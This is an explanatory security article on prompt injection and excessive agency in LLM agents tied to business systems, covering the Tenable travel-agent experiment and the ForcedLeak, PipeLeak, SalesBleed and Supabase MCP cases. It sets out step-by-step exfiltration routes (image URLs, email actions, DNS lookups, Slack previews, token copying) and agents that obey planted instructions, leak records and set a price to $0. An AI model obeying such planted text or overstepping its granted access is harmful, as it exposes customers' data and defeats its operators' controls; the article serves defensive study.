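# Prompt injection and excessive agency when language models are connected to business APIs

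## How a language model is connected to business systems, and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. On its own it can draft a letter or summarise a contract, but it cannot look up a customer's order or issue a refund. To let it do such work, companies connect it to their systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined calls that one program uses to request data or actions from another. A tool is a function that the surrounding program can run when the model outputs a request for it, such as querying a database or sending an email. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, letting it choose and call tools until a task is done.

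Four faults recur in these connections. Attackers plant instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. Interfaces carry out requests without checking who sent them. Tools that fetch web pages reach addresses inside a company's network. Developers give tools more power than the task needs, which makes every other mistake more harmful.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a retailer runs a support agent with a tool named `get_order`, which looks up an order by its number. A customer asks where order 4471 is.

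1. The retailer's program sends the model one long text, called the context. It holds the developer's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each.
2. The model returns a short piece of structured text: the function name `get_order` and the argument 4471. Nothing has yet happened in any database.
3. The program reads that text and runs the query, using its own credentials for the order database.
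4. The program adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. The model then returns either another tool call or a reply for the customer.

Untrusted text enters this loop through the customer's message and through the tool result in step 4. The tool result is easier to forget because it arrives from the company's own systems. But an order record may contain a delivery note that a buyer typed, a mailbox contains messages from strangers, and a web page contains whatever its owner put there. Untrusted text can also enter through tool descriptions when a company takes its tools from outside suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024, has made this common by letting agents call tools offered by separate programs known as MCP servers.

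At step 3, the retailer's program queries the database under its own authority. The database checks the program's credentials and has no information about the customer unless the developer passes some along. If the program uses a single account that can read every order, a customer who gets the model to produce 4472 instead of 4471 sees a stranger's order, even though the database is working as its administrator configured it.

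### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker enters the text themselves, for instance by typing it into the retailer's support chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves the text in content that the model will read later, so they don't need access to the chat.

David C gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A company uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter has done nothing unusual and may never see the line.

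The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, when most applications passed a model little more than what the user had typed. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. When an application retrieves content by itself, anyone who can write to one of its sources can try to steer it without taking part in the conversation.

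Usage of the term has since drifted. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses it only for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and uses "jailbreaking" for a user coaxing a model into saying something its maker forbids. He separates the two because developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to see it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor and leave their own applications undefended. The security literature, however, applies "prompt injection" to both the direct and the indirect form. The direct form is a danger to a business whenever the person chatting with an agent has fewer permissions than the agent's tools.

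### Why there is no complete fix

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or alter the whole database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database the fixed structure of the query separately from the values to fill in. The database engine then cannot interpret a value as a command, whatever the value contains.

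David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that nothing equivalent exists for language models. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token. The developer's instructions, the customer's question and the hidden line in the CV are all in that sequence. Developers can scan for suspicious text, train a model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or label outside content. According to David C, these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself lacks, so prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

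His claim is about guarantees, so it allows for models that attackers rarely mislead. Models have improved a good deal since he made it. Willison reports a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in the coding tool Claude Code. But those attempts drew on 72 prepared scenarios, and an attacker can write others. Willison would like to see more independent confirmation, and he points out that a filter that stops 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Simple blocklists do even worse, because anyone can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways.

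If the fault in the model is permanent, the system around it has to limit the harm. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the agent has, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. If a company cannot tolerate that outcome, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice. Elsewhere he recommends setting limits in ordinary code, which behaves the same way whatever the model produces. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no tool that a stranger should not use. Logging also helps, because attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, and the failed tool calls can reveal them.

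### Whose authority, and who checks it

David C compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem rather than to SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The retailer's agent is open to this trick because it is allowed to read every order, the customer is allowed to read only one, and the customer's words determine which order the agent requests. In conventional software, developers prevent this by checking the original caller's rights on each request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no check inside the model can do the same.

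A check outside the model can control access to orders through authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who is calling, which the retailer's login page does. Authorization determines what an identified caller may do, and the order system does this if it refuses to show order 4472 to the customer who placed order 4471. Systems often have one without the other. For example, a shop that requires customers to log in but then lets any of them open any order has authentication without authorization.

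Developers sometimes try to put these checks into the prompt by instructing the model to confirm a customer's identity before it reveals anything. That instruction is only more text in the same context, and other text there can lead the model to ignore it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends that the systems the tools call handle authorization and check every request against a policy. They usually do this with an access token, a string that grants its holder access to a service and has a scope, the list of operations it permits. If the agent passes on a token issued for one customer, with a scope that covers reading orders, the order system can refuse any request except one to read that customer's orders, whatever the model has produced. MCP has its own rules for these tokens.

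Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to an address the attacker chose, often one reachable only from inside the server's network. A tool that fetches web pages for a model is an obvious target, because anyone who can steer the model can choose the address. They might choose a cloud metadata service that returns the machine's access credentials.

### Excessive agency and its three causes

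An agent can do harm only through its tools. It has excessive agency when it has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs, which are the three causes OWASP identifies. OWASP's definition applies whether the damage is triggered by a planted instruction, a badly worded request or a model error, so even a company with no attackers has reason to care.

**Excessive functionality** means that an agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its job does not require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents from a store might install a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. A team might also try out a tool during development, replace it with a better one and forget to disconnect it. The extreme case is an open-ended tool, such as one that can run any command on the machine when the agent only has to write a file.

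A tool has **excessive permissions** when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. For example, a tool that only reads data may connect to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. Or a tool that should open one employee's documents may log in with an account that can open everybody's.

**Excessive autonomy** means the agent takes consequential steps that nobody has confirmed. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user.

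The remedy for the first two is least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its current task requires. An agent that recommends products needs to read the products table, but it doesn't need to write to it or access any other table. The database account's permission settings should enforce these limits.

OWASP uses a mailbox assistant to show how the causes combine. A user wants summaries of incoming mail, but the developer has chosen a tool that can also send messages. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could have prevented this by choosing a tool that only reads mail, connecting to the mail service with a read-only token, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. None of these changes would make the model harder to mislead.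 Limiting how many messages the tool can send per hour would not stop the theft, but it would reduce the amount stolen and leave more time to notice.

The three are not equally dependable. A read-only token works on every request, but an approval step works only while the person approving is attentive. Willison cites an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent and approved its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for an automated alternative. Still, the direction of the result is believable to anyone who has clicked through many permission prompts, and it is a reason to reserve human approval for a few rare and serious actions.

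### Three conditions for data theft

Willison offers a simpler test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted content can contain instructions that cause the agent to collect private data with its tools and send it out of the system to a place the attacker can read. Security specialists call this last step exfiltration.

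Companies usually build this combination unintentionally, by adding individually reasonable tools one at a time. Willison's example of a single product with all three parts is the MCP server of GitHub, a platform where developers store code. The server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that outsiders may be able to see. The outward channel is the hardest of the three to recognise, because any tool that requests a web address can send data out in the address itself. A chat window that loads images automatically can do the same, and so can a link that the user clicks.

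Removing one condition prevents the theft, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, takes this approach by using fixed rules to restrict outgoing network requests. It does not keep injected text from reaching the model, so a planted instruction can still distort an answer.

Willison describes two cases from 2026 that show that closing the channel takes care. In one, Anthropic had limited the page-fetching tool in its Claude chat service to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, to prevent attackers from getting the model to put private data in an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched. Ayush Paul, a researcher, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for the model to spell out the user's name by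 following the links one after another. The sequence of visits gave him the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

The other case involved an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default reach only certain domains, including Anthropic's own API, which accepted uploads from anyone with an account. The security firm PromptArmor got the agent to upload a user's files there under an attacker's account, from which the attacker could download them. The allowlist worked as designed, since the API was a permitted destination.

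Willison's test covers only data theft. An agent that can delete records or change prices can do serious damage even if it has no way to send data out.

### A worked example: the travel agent that sold a trip for $0

Most of these faults appeared together in a small experiment. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable built a travel agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that lets employees create agents without writing code. They stored invented customer names and card details in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. Without an employee's involvement, the agent could create a reservation, retrieve one to send a summary, and update one when a customer wanted new dates or more guests. It also had a price list for extras such as a spa day. According to SecurityBrief UK, the researchers had instructed the agent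 to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

When first asked which actions it could perform, the agent declined to answer. After the request was reworded to resemble an instruction from its developer, the agent listed every action with a description.

Next they requested reservations 23 to 25, which Tenable describes as a straightforward request. Tenable had chosen SharePoint's action for retrieving a single item over the one for retrieving several, expecting this to limit each customer to one record. The agent ran the single-item action once per number and returned all three reservations, including the card details.

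Finally, the researchers told the agent to change the price of a trip. The action for updating dates and guest numbers could also write to the price field, and the agent changed the price from $1,000 to $0.

| What the agent did | Cause | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Listed its own actions | Direct prompt injection | Nothing reliable; developers should treat the list as public |
| Returned other customers' reservations | Excessive permissions, with no authorization check | A lookup limited to the logged-in customer's records |
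| Included card details in the reply | Excessive permissions | Card data in a separate store that the agent cannot read |
| Overwrote the price | Excessive functionality | An update tool that writes only dates and guest numbers |
| Let the $0 booking stand | Excessive autonomy | Staff approval, or a billing program that recalculates the price |

Functionality and permissions are hard to separate here. Tenable treats the price field as a matter of edit permissions, but narrowing either the tool or the account behind it would have protected the field. Injection and missing authorization are easier to tell apart. The agent disclosed the card details in response to an ordinary question, so a model that resisted every injection might still have disclosed them. The agent's only defence was the sentence about verifying identity, and no system behind it checked anything.

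Willison's three conditions were also present, though they were easy to miss. The private data was in SharePoint, and the untrusted content was the customer's message. The attacker was in the chat and could receive the data in the agent's reply, so restricting web requests would not have stopped the leak. The free trip did not require any way to send data out.

Tenable similarly recommends listing every tool and the data it can reach, keeping sensitive fields in separate data stores, and restricting write access to particular fields. The researchers built the agent themselves and filled it with dummy records, and Tenable sells a product for this kind of problem. The experiment therefore shows that a plausible-looking agent can fail in these ways, but not how many real agents do.

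### How OWASP ranks the risks

The closest thing to evidence on how often these problems occur is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. In the latest edition, published in August 2026, OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second, as in 2025. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third.

The method also changed from earlier editions, which relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. In this edition, practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of each ranking and incident data the remaining quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. The project's leaders kept the data's share low so that one unrepresentative year could not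 overturn the vote.

Practitioners and the incident record disagreed sharply about prompt injection. Based on incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were simply rare or if the damage done by an injected agent were recorded under another heading, such as data disclosure. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh.

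Excessive agency has firmer support, because the vote and the incidents pointed the same way. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, said the two agreed more clearly on this risk than on any other. Invicti writes the same, though it also calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry on which the vote and the data fully agree. Excessive agency's rise of three places is harder to interpret, because it coincided with both the change of method and companies' shift from building chat windows to building agents with tools. The published ranking does not separate these influences.

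The new edition advises developers to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that when it first appeared, the community thought developers could largely avoid prompt injection by taking enough care, as with SQL injection. He said this had turned out to be false.

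Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restraint. He told ReversingLabs that companies will respond by placing more gates and approval steps in front of their agents, and that an agent without enough freedom cannot find and repair its own security gaps. He would invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. His objection has some merit for approval steps, which slow an agent down and where people tend to approve requests without checking them. It is much weaker for a database account restricted to reading one table, since the agent keeps all the access it needs for the task. Quick detection also helps little after card numbers have leaked.

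## Salesforce Agentforce: instructions planted in a public sales form

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, in which companies keep records of their customers, prospects and deals. Its product Agentforce lets those companies run agents that read the records, draft messages and carry out actions. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature collects leads, which are people or companies that might buy something, through a form on a public website. Visitors don't need an account to fill it in. They enter a name, an employer, an email address and a description of what they want, and Salesforce stores the answers as a new CRM record.

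Strangers can therefore write text into a company's sales database, and an agent will later read it. Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies showed that text entered in such a form could make Agentforce leak other people's records. Salesforce responded to each disclosure with a fix, but the second and third companies each found another way to get the data out.

### An image request to an expired domain

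Sasi Levi and colleagues at the security company Noma found the first flaw, ForcedLeak, and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Noma's report rates the flaw 9.4 on the CVSS severity scale. Nytro (2025) reposted the report on a security forum in *ForcedLeak*.

The researchers first looked for a form field with enough room for instructions. The first-name and company fields accepted 40 characters each, and the last-name and email fields accepted 80, but the description field accepted 42,000. They also asked the agent what colour red and yellow make, and it answered. They took this as a sign that the agent was not confined to sales questions, which gives an attacker more freedom in what to request.

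The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field. Salesforce stores the record, and the instructions have no effect until an agent reads them.
2. An employee asks the agent to check that lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results.
3. The agent retrieves the record, which puts the attacker's text into the same context as the employee's request. The model acts on both.
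4. Following the planted instructions, the agent queries the CRM for the email addresses of the other leads.
5. The model ends its answer with an image whose web address contains those email addresses. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it requests the image, and the attacker's server logs the full address, including the data.

Salesforce's content security policy, which restricts the domains from which a browser may load images, should have blocked the last step. But one allowed domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. The policy identified the domain only by name, so the browser loaded the image even though the domain had a new owner.

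In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls this a classic case of his three conditions for data theft. Salesforce removed the third condition, a way to send the data out, by taking back control of the expired domain and, from 8 September 2025, enforcing an allowlist called Trusted URLs. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, an administrator must approve every external address that an agent generates or calls. Salesforce's own standard addresses are allowed by default.

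According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, Salesforce replaces every address that is not on the list with a fixed placeholder before an agent's answer appears in the Salesforce web app. This prevents the browser from requesting images from those addresses and the employee from clicking links to them. It also disables fake login screens that load content from an attacker's server.

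The protection depends on what administrators put on the list. TechNadu notes that approving a domain permits it throughout the company's Salesforce system, not only for agents. PromptArmor warns against broad entries that allow sites where anyone can publish. Yet some useful connections need such sites. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a setup guide for a related product, uses Google Docs as its example address. Anyone with a Google account can publish a document there, so a link to an attacker's document could pass the check.

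Salesforce told The Hacker News (2025) that its services would enforce the list "to ensure no malicious links are called or generated". That commitment covered only links, but Agentforce agents could also send email.

### Email as the way out

In April 2026 Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak, which again began with a public lead form. When an employee asked the agent to review the lead, the planted instructions made it retrieve CRM data and email it to an outside address. Claw Times reports that Capsule found no cap on how much data could leave this way. In Capsule's demonstration, a single form submission extracted lead records in bulk.

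Trusted URLs could not stop this, because the agent sent the data with an action the company had given it for legitimate correspondence, rather than through a web address in its answer.

A Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for email actions. Salesforce had not issued a CVE or a public advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule disclosed it, according to Claw Times.

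Salesforce had been adding confirmation steps since the previous summer. In two notices from August 2025, listed among its *Security Advisories*, it required confirmation for ten named actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details. In the second notice, it said it was applying the measure to all standard Agentforce actions, although none of the ten named actions is a general email action. It also advised customers to require confirmation for sensitive actions they had built themselves.

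Those custom actions remain a weak point. They can send emails and call outside services without confirmation unless the operator turns it on for each action, according to *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks* by the security company Adversa AI. Where confirmation is on, an employee who has asked the agent to reply to a lead expects to approve an email, and has to notice if the recipient or contents are wrong.

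### The same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Studio

Capsule disclosed a similar flaw, ShareLeak, in Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product that Tenable used for its travel agent. An attacker could enter instructions in a SharePoint form connected to an agent, trigger the agent's other actions and have customer data sent to the attacker's email address, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026).

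Microsoft, unlike Salesforce, gave its flaw a public identifier, CVE-2026-21520. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dates from 22 January. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) breaks down the flaw's severity score of 7.5. An attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by a victim. This could cause a serious loss of confidentiality but would not affect the integrity or availability of data.

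PipeLeak had no CVE, which made the flaw harder to find for anyone who relies on public vulnerability databases. Customers had no patch to install, because both vendors fixed their own cloud services.

Claw Times makes the unconfirmed claim that data theft remained possible after Microsoft's patch. Neither the CVE record nor Security Boulevard's account supports this, but the record doesn't rule it out either, because Microsoft last updated it on 1 April, before news of Capsule's findings appeared in mid-April. A weaker version of the claim is plausible, since an agent that keeps its email action could still leak data if an attacker found another way to plant instructions.

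### How a DNS lookup can carry data

Zenity, another security company, published the third Salesforce disclosure, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026. The attack also started with a Web-to-Lead form, but it sent data out despite the Trusted URLs control that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak.

Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes the method as exfiltration through the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates domain names into the numerical addresses computers use to connect. Anyone who owns a domain can run the server that answers DNS queries about names within it. Suppose an attacker owns the domain `attacker.example` and wants to learn a customer's name and the size of its deal.

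1. The planted instructions make the agent produce an address that begins with the data, such as `acme-50000.attacker.example`.
2. The employee's browser tries to load something from that address. It needs the numerical address first, so it sends the whole name to a DNS resolver, usually one run by the employer or an internet provider.
3. The resolver has no stored answer for this name, so it forwards the question to the attacker's DNS server.
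4. That server logs the name, and the attacker reads from the log that Acme has a deal worth 50,000.

The attacker has the data as soon as their server receives the DNS query, even if the server never answers or a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. A full DNS name can hold only about 250 characters, so stealing a lot of data takes many lookups, but a company name and a deal size fit easily into one.

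Trusted URLs should have removed the address before it reached the browser. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences. He describes the leak as an image request, as in ForcedLeak, with the data in the image's address. His account is compatible with Poireault's, because a browser must look up a server's name before requesting an image from it. Antipov adds that Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already been sent.

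SalesBleed also included two problems involving Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack automatically fetches linked pages to build previews, so a link containing CRM data leaked that data as soon as the link appeared in a message. The agent could also reply in Slack conversations without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send employees phishing messages under the trusted agent's name.

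Press reports call these attacks "zero-click" because the employee does not have to click a malicious link. In Antipov's account, an employee still has to ask Agentforce to process the lead. But the planted record stays in the database, so the instructions could take effect on any later request about it.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Poireault writes that Salesforce fixed the URL bypass on 18 August. Antipov and 三村 (2026), in the Japanese report *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, give 19 August, the day the fix was confirmed. Salesforce's correction to the sender information in Slack was confirmed on 20 August, and the last fix, which requires a user's approval before the agent posts, was confirmed on 21 September. Fixing all the problems therefore took 16 weeks, although Poireault treats the August repair of the URL bypass as the final fix.

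| Disclosure | Entry | Data reached | Way out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Noma, September 2025) | Description field of a Web-to-Lead form | Email addresses of other leads | Image request to an expired domain that was still on the allowlist | Domain recovered; Trusted URLs enforced |
| PipeLeak (Capsule, April 2026) | Public lead form | Lead records, in bulk | The agent's own email action | Human confirmation by default for email actions |
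| SalesBleed (Zenity, September 2026) | Web-to-Lead form | Leads and customer accounts, including deal sizes | DNS lookup past Trusted URLs; Slack link previews | URL check repaired; Slack posts show who prompted them and need approval |

### Evidence of abuse

All of these were researchers' demonstrations, and there is no good evidence that criminals used any of them. 三村 found no exploitation of SalesBleed in public material. Exploit Intel shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation of ShareLeak as "none". Noma's report discusses what ForcedLeak could have done "if exploited". OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an incident database entry with AI-generated text, does describe the April flaws as exploited in practice, but the other accounts of those flaws do not support that description.

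The lack of reported victims is only modestly reassuring, because a request for an image or a DNS lookup looks much like ordinary browsing, and an email from a sales agent looks like ordinary correspondence. The planted record itself would be the clearest trace, so Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions or formatting.

The companies that found these flaws also sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Salesforce's fixes are reasonable confirmation that the flaws were real, but they do not show how many customers were exposed by the way their agents were set up.

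### Whether the fixes reached the cause

A critic could say that Salesforce kept blocking routes for data to leave while its agents still read text from strangers and had broad rights to query the database. The record largely supports this. Noma had listed four weaknesses behind ForcedLeak: loose limits on what the agent could query, poor checking of form fields, an allowlist with an expired domain, and employee questions that an attacker could predict. Salesforce's announced fixes dealt with the allowlist. Seven months later, a lead form again worked as an entry point, as one did once more in SalesBleed. Adversa AI also lists Web-to-Lead forms among the routes by which an attacker's text reaches the agent.

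The criticism needs one correction because SalesBleed's main leak, unlike PipeLeak's, went through an exit that Salesforce had already closed with a URL filter. A bug in the filter let researchers get past it. Even a complete list of exits would not have been enough, because the control on each one also has to work.

An agent that answers new enquiries can hardly avoid reading text from strangers. According to PromptArmor, Salesforce offers a detector for injected instructions, which is still in beta testing, and a data-masking feature that replaces sensitive values with placeholders before they reach the model. A model that receives only a placeholder cannot put the real email address into a link. But masking has to be switched on, and it covers only the data the administrator selects. The ready-made patterns include names, email addresses and card numbers but not deal sizes, which a company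 would have to mask by field.

Query rights are easier to narrow. The employee in ForcedLeak asked about one lead. If the agent's query tool had been limited to that record during the task, the agent following the planted instructions could have retrieved only what the attacker had typed into the form.

An ordinary permission check would probably not have achieved this. According to Antipov, the agent in SalesBleed could query whatever the employee was entitled to see, and a salesperson may well be entitled to see every lead. The database's rules would then have allowed the query. David C's rule of thumb, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it processes, suggests a stricter limit. Once the agent has read a form submission, it should lose access to other customers' records until it finishes with that submission.

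An agent limited to one record, however, cannot check whether the same person has enquired before or compare the enquiry with earlier deals. A company could recover part of this by having ordinary code look for duplicates and return only a yes or no. The limit's protective effect is inferred from how the three attacks worked, but the inference is fairly safe because each attack took data that the employee's request did not require.

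The case for Salesforce's approach is that prompt injection has no complete fix, so a vendor has to combine several partial ones. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* quotes a Salesforce spokesperson as saying that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". Salesforce's August 2025 notices present confirmation as a way to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, but do not promise that it will prevent them. PromptArmor makes the strongest argument for URL filtering, which is that several kinds of attack work only if the attacker's URL stays in the agent's answer, so removing it stops them all, however the instructions are worded. PromptArmor also says that tool calls need a separate defence, such as human approval.

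This is a good argument for keeping the filter and the confirmation steps. ForcedLeak's original route no longer works, and later researchers had to find either another exit or a bug. But controls on exits need constant repair, and Salesforce is not the only vendor with this problem. According to Zenity, Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025, an attack in which a crafted email made the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an image address on a trusted Microsoft domain. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new ways to steal data from the same assistant without the user clicking anything. Limiting what an agent can query while it handles a stranger's text would reduce the loss through any exit, including undiscovered ones.

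## Supabase: a support ticket and a database key with full access

In SalesBleed, Agentforce could query whatever the employee using it was allowed to see. A coding agent connected to a company's database can have much broader access, because the developer using it builds and maintains the whole system. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated the danger on Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers. Instructions in a customer's support ticket led a developer's agent to copy secret access tokens into the ticket thread, where the customer could read them.

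### How the demonstration worked

The example was a customer support application. Two of its tables, `support_tickets` and `support_messages`, held ordinary correspondence. Another, `integration_tokens`, held credentials for outside services. The developer worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had connected it to the database through Supabase's MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's account of the attack, which ran as follows:

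1. The attacker files a ticket as a customer. The text addresses the coding agent and tells it to read `integration_tokens` and post the contents as a new message in the ticket.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent retrieves the ticket's messages, which puts the attacker's text into its context.
4. The model requests two database queries. One reads every row of `integration_tokens`, and the other inserts those rows into `support_messages`. The MCP server runs both.
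5. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads the tokens.

Willison points out that this single MCP server met all three of his conditions for data theft. The data left through the support application itself, so the attacker needed no image request or outgoing email.

### Row-level security and the service key

The application used row-level security (RLS) to stop customers from reading each other's data. RLS is a set of rules, stored in the database, that determine which rows each user may see or change. For example, a rule might let customers read a message only if it belongs to a ticket they opened. When a customer's session requests all messages, the database returns only those from that customer's tickets, even if a programmer forgot to filter the results in the application.

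Supabase runs on PostgreSQL (Postgres), a widely used open-source database. Postgres applies these rules according to the role a program connects under, and some roles, including Supabase's `service_role`, are exempt. The `service_role` is meant for trusted programs on a company's own servers, such as a billing job that has to read every customer's account. The agent in the demonstration connected with this role.

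Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describe how the application divided its rights:

| Who | Rights in the database | Access to the secret tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Create tickets and messages, and see only their own | None |
| Support staff | Read and answer tickets assigned to them or their team | None |
| Developer | Administer the project | Yes, but the developer asked only for tickets |
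| Developer's agent | Read and change every row in every table, through `service_role` | Yes |

The agent was a confused deputy because it used a database role with full access to carry out instructions from the person with the fewest rights.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that MCP bypasses row-level security and says the rules remain fully enforced, but concedes that the MCP server ran at a higher privilege in this case. These statements can both be true because the rules still restricted customers and support staff, while the agent's role was exempt from them. A company could therefore have checked its rules before connecting the agent and found no errors.

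### An illustrative permission count

As an invented example, suppose the database has 20 tables and a role can have permission to read, insert, update or delete rows in each, for a total of 20 × 4 = 80 possible permissions. Reviewing tickets requires only two of these, to read `support_tickets` and `support_messages`. A key that grants all 80 gives the agent 78 permissions it doesn't need.

The attack used two of those 78, reading `integration_tokens` and inserting into `support_messages`. Without either one, it would have failed.

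The number of permissions is a poor measure of danger, however. Read-only access removes 60 of the 80 permissions but still lets the agent read the secrets in `integration_tokens`, the table the attacker wanted. Removing only the permission to read that table leaves 79 permissions but stops the agent from reading the secrets.

An agent that answers tickets as well as reviewing them needs a third permission, to insert messages. An attacker could then use the agent to copy other customers' messages into the attacker's own ticket, even if the agent had no access to the tokens. To prevent that, the developer would need a row-level rule that confines the agent to the ticket it is handling, similar to the one-record limit that would have contained the Agentforce attacks.

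### Which restriction breaks which step

| Step | Restriction that would have stopped it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the attacker's text | No access to customer messages for an agent that can read secrets | This agent cannot review tickets |
| The agent reads `integration_tokens` | A database role without permission to read that table | Work on the integrations needs a separate connection |
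| The agent writes to the ticket | A read-only connection | The agent cannot post replies or correct data |
| The attacker reads the new message | Staff approval before a message becomes visible to the customer | Slower replies, and staff have to notice the problem |

The first two restrictions work well together. Tansive, which develops a tool for controlling agents, rebuilt the case in *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* with a separate connection for each job. No connection gave an agent both the attacker's text and the secret tokens. The connection for application developers could use every table except `integration_tokens`, and a script checked each query before it ran and rejected the one that asked for the tokens. The connection for operations engineers could read the tokens but not the customers' messages.

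Tansive's developer acknowledges that ordinary Postgres roles could have done the same job here. That weakens Pomerium's argument that a central gateway, which checks every request between agents and their tools, is the only viable design. Pomerium sells such a gateway. A gateway may well be useful to a company whose agents use many products with different permission systems, but for a single Postgres database, the built-in roles are simpler and probably harder to evade. Postgres checks which tables a query actually uses, whereas an outside script has to work this out from the query's text.

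### What Supabase's measures stop

In its response, published on 16 September 2025, Supabase said it knew of no reported case in which a customer had lost data through MCP. The post's author at first wanted to dispute the demonstration's setup but came to accept it as realistic. Many people who build applications with AI work alone, directly on the production database that holds their customers' data, and have no security team to object.

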